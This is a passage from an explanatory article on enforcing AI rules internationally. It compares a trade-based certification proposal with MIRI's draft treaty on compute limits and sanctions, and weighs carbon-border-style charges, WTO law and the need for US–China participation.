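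This would put more pressure on a developer in Abu Dhabi. In the earlier example, the EU alone could threaten $3 billion of a company's $20 billion yearly profit. States that together account for 70 percent of its profits could threaten $14 billion and also cut off its supply of new chips. The host government would also have more to lose, because all its other AI companies would be shut out too. A state might accept that for a single very valuable developer, but its other companies would object.

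Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. They note that 76 percent of countries complied with the international money-laundering standards in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but admit it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. Their aviation figures have a similar weakness. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though traffic grew enormously, but aircraft also improved greatly.

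The proposal leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which is a large gap. A government that wanted to protect a developer could turn its research into a defence project. The strong version of the proposal could also unravel if a major market left, since the remaining members would then be giving up trade for a much weaker threat.

### The enforcement terms of a draft treaty

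The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

| | Certification proposal | MIRI's draft |
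|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Needs a licence | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | No licence | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Chips under supervision | Data centres above about 1,000 chips | Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent |
| Consequence for states outside | Loss of trade in AI products and inputs | Loss of chips and chipmaking tools, then sanctions and possibly disruption |

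The limit of 16 chips looks extreme, but it follows from the lower thresholds. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need

10^22 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

to reach the level at which monitoring starts. They would need about five years to reach the prohibited level.

Unlike the certification proposal, MIRI's draft also restricts research on better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

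The two approaches differ most in how they treat a state that refuses to join. Under certification, that state could accept the loss of trade and continue the research. MIRI's draft does not allow this, because MIRI believes that one such project could kill everyone. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. That wording is broad enough to include sabotage or military force, which could start a war with a well-armed state.

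If the danger is as great as MIRI thinks, trade penalties alone would be too weak, since a government that expected a decisive military advantage would accept them. But threatening force would be far out of proportion to most of the harms that current laws address, such as fraud or careless testing.

### Charging for non-compliance

A group of states could also charge for non-compliance instead of banning the product. The EU does this with its carbon border charge, which has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers have to pay for their carbon emissions, and without the border charge they could avoid paying by moving abroad and shipping the same goods back.

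Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel and making each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The European carbon price is €80 per tonne, and the foreign producer has already paid €10 per tonne at home. Once the EU has phased out the free allowances its own producers receive, in 2034, the importer will owe

1,000 × 2 × (80 − 10) = €140,000

The foreign government can collect this money itself by raising its own carbon price, which gives it a reason to regulate. Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market in July 2025, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium that year. Both had other reasons, but the timing suggests the charge played a part. The charge has also met resistance. Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization, and the EU promised the United States in August 2025 to work on more flexible treatment.

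AI research is much harder to measure than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and engineers can estimate emissions from the fuel a plant burns. The number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is, and it becomes less reliable over time. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take only about 4 × 10^22 in three years, so a threshold fixed at today's level would miss it. Some of the riskiest research also never goes into a product, and models sent over a network don't pass through customs.

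An AI law could copy the EU's partial answer to missing data. If an importer can't document its emissions, the EU uses a default value that is meant to be unfavourable. Members could likewise treat a model as untested and very large unless its developer opened its records.

A charge could remove the financial advantage of training in a country with lax rules. If a developer saved $300 million a year by skipping safety tests, members could charge it the same amount to sell in their markets. But paying would not make the model safer, so a charge suits rules about documentation or routine testing much better than a ban on research that might cause a catastrophe.

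### Objections to joint enforcement

Poorer states may lack the money and experts to run an AI regulator, and would then lose access to chips and customers for reasons unrelated to dangerous research. Trager and colleagues reply that the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of any state that asked. They also want it to share safe AI technology and give such states seats on its board. There is a small precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to train Kyrgyzstan's officials after a 2016 audit found safety problems there.

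The anti-money-laundering regime is a less comforting example of joint enforcement. A 2021 IMF working paper estimated that capital inflows to countries on its "grey list" fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Poor states would need help, and someone to fund it, before the restrictions began.

Trade law is a second difficulty, because World Trade Organization members generally may not discriminate among one another's products. Trager and colleagues argue that exceptions for health, safety and national security would cover the restrictions. Judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would be enough. An agreed international standard would help a state defend its restrictions on each of these points.

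The security exception may be narrower than this suggests. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American claim that the exception covered tariffs on steel, because there was no war or comparable emergency in international relations. But the practical risk is small, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, and a government that loses can appeal and leave the case undecided. For the same reason, a poor state that members had excluded unfairly might never get a final ruling.

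The last objection is that both plans need the United States and China. Most leading developers are there, and China's market is large enough to support its own developers. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

Trager and colleagues answer that a smaller group could start, others could join later, and the most advanced states could have guaranteed seats on the board. Lancieri and colleagues also expect countries with similar interests to form clubs, but they think the stakes are high enough to push governments towards isolation. A club that included the United States but not China could still deter a developer from moving to Abu Dhabi or Singapore, though it would do little about research in China.

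MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge from the start, but its drafters concede that the political will for this doesn't exist. Trump and Xi did agree in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but their governments have so far been unable to extend the trade truce beyond January.
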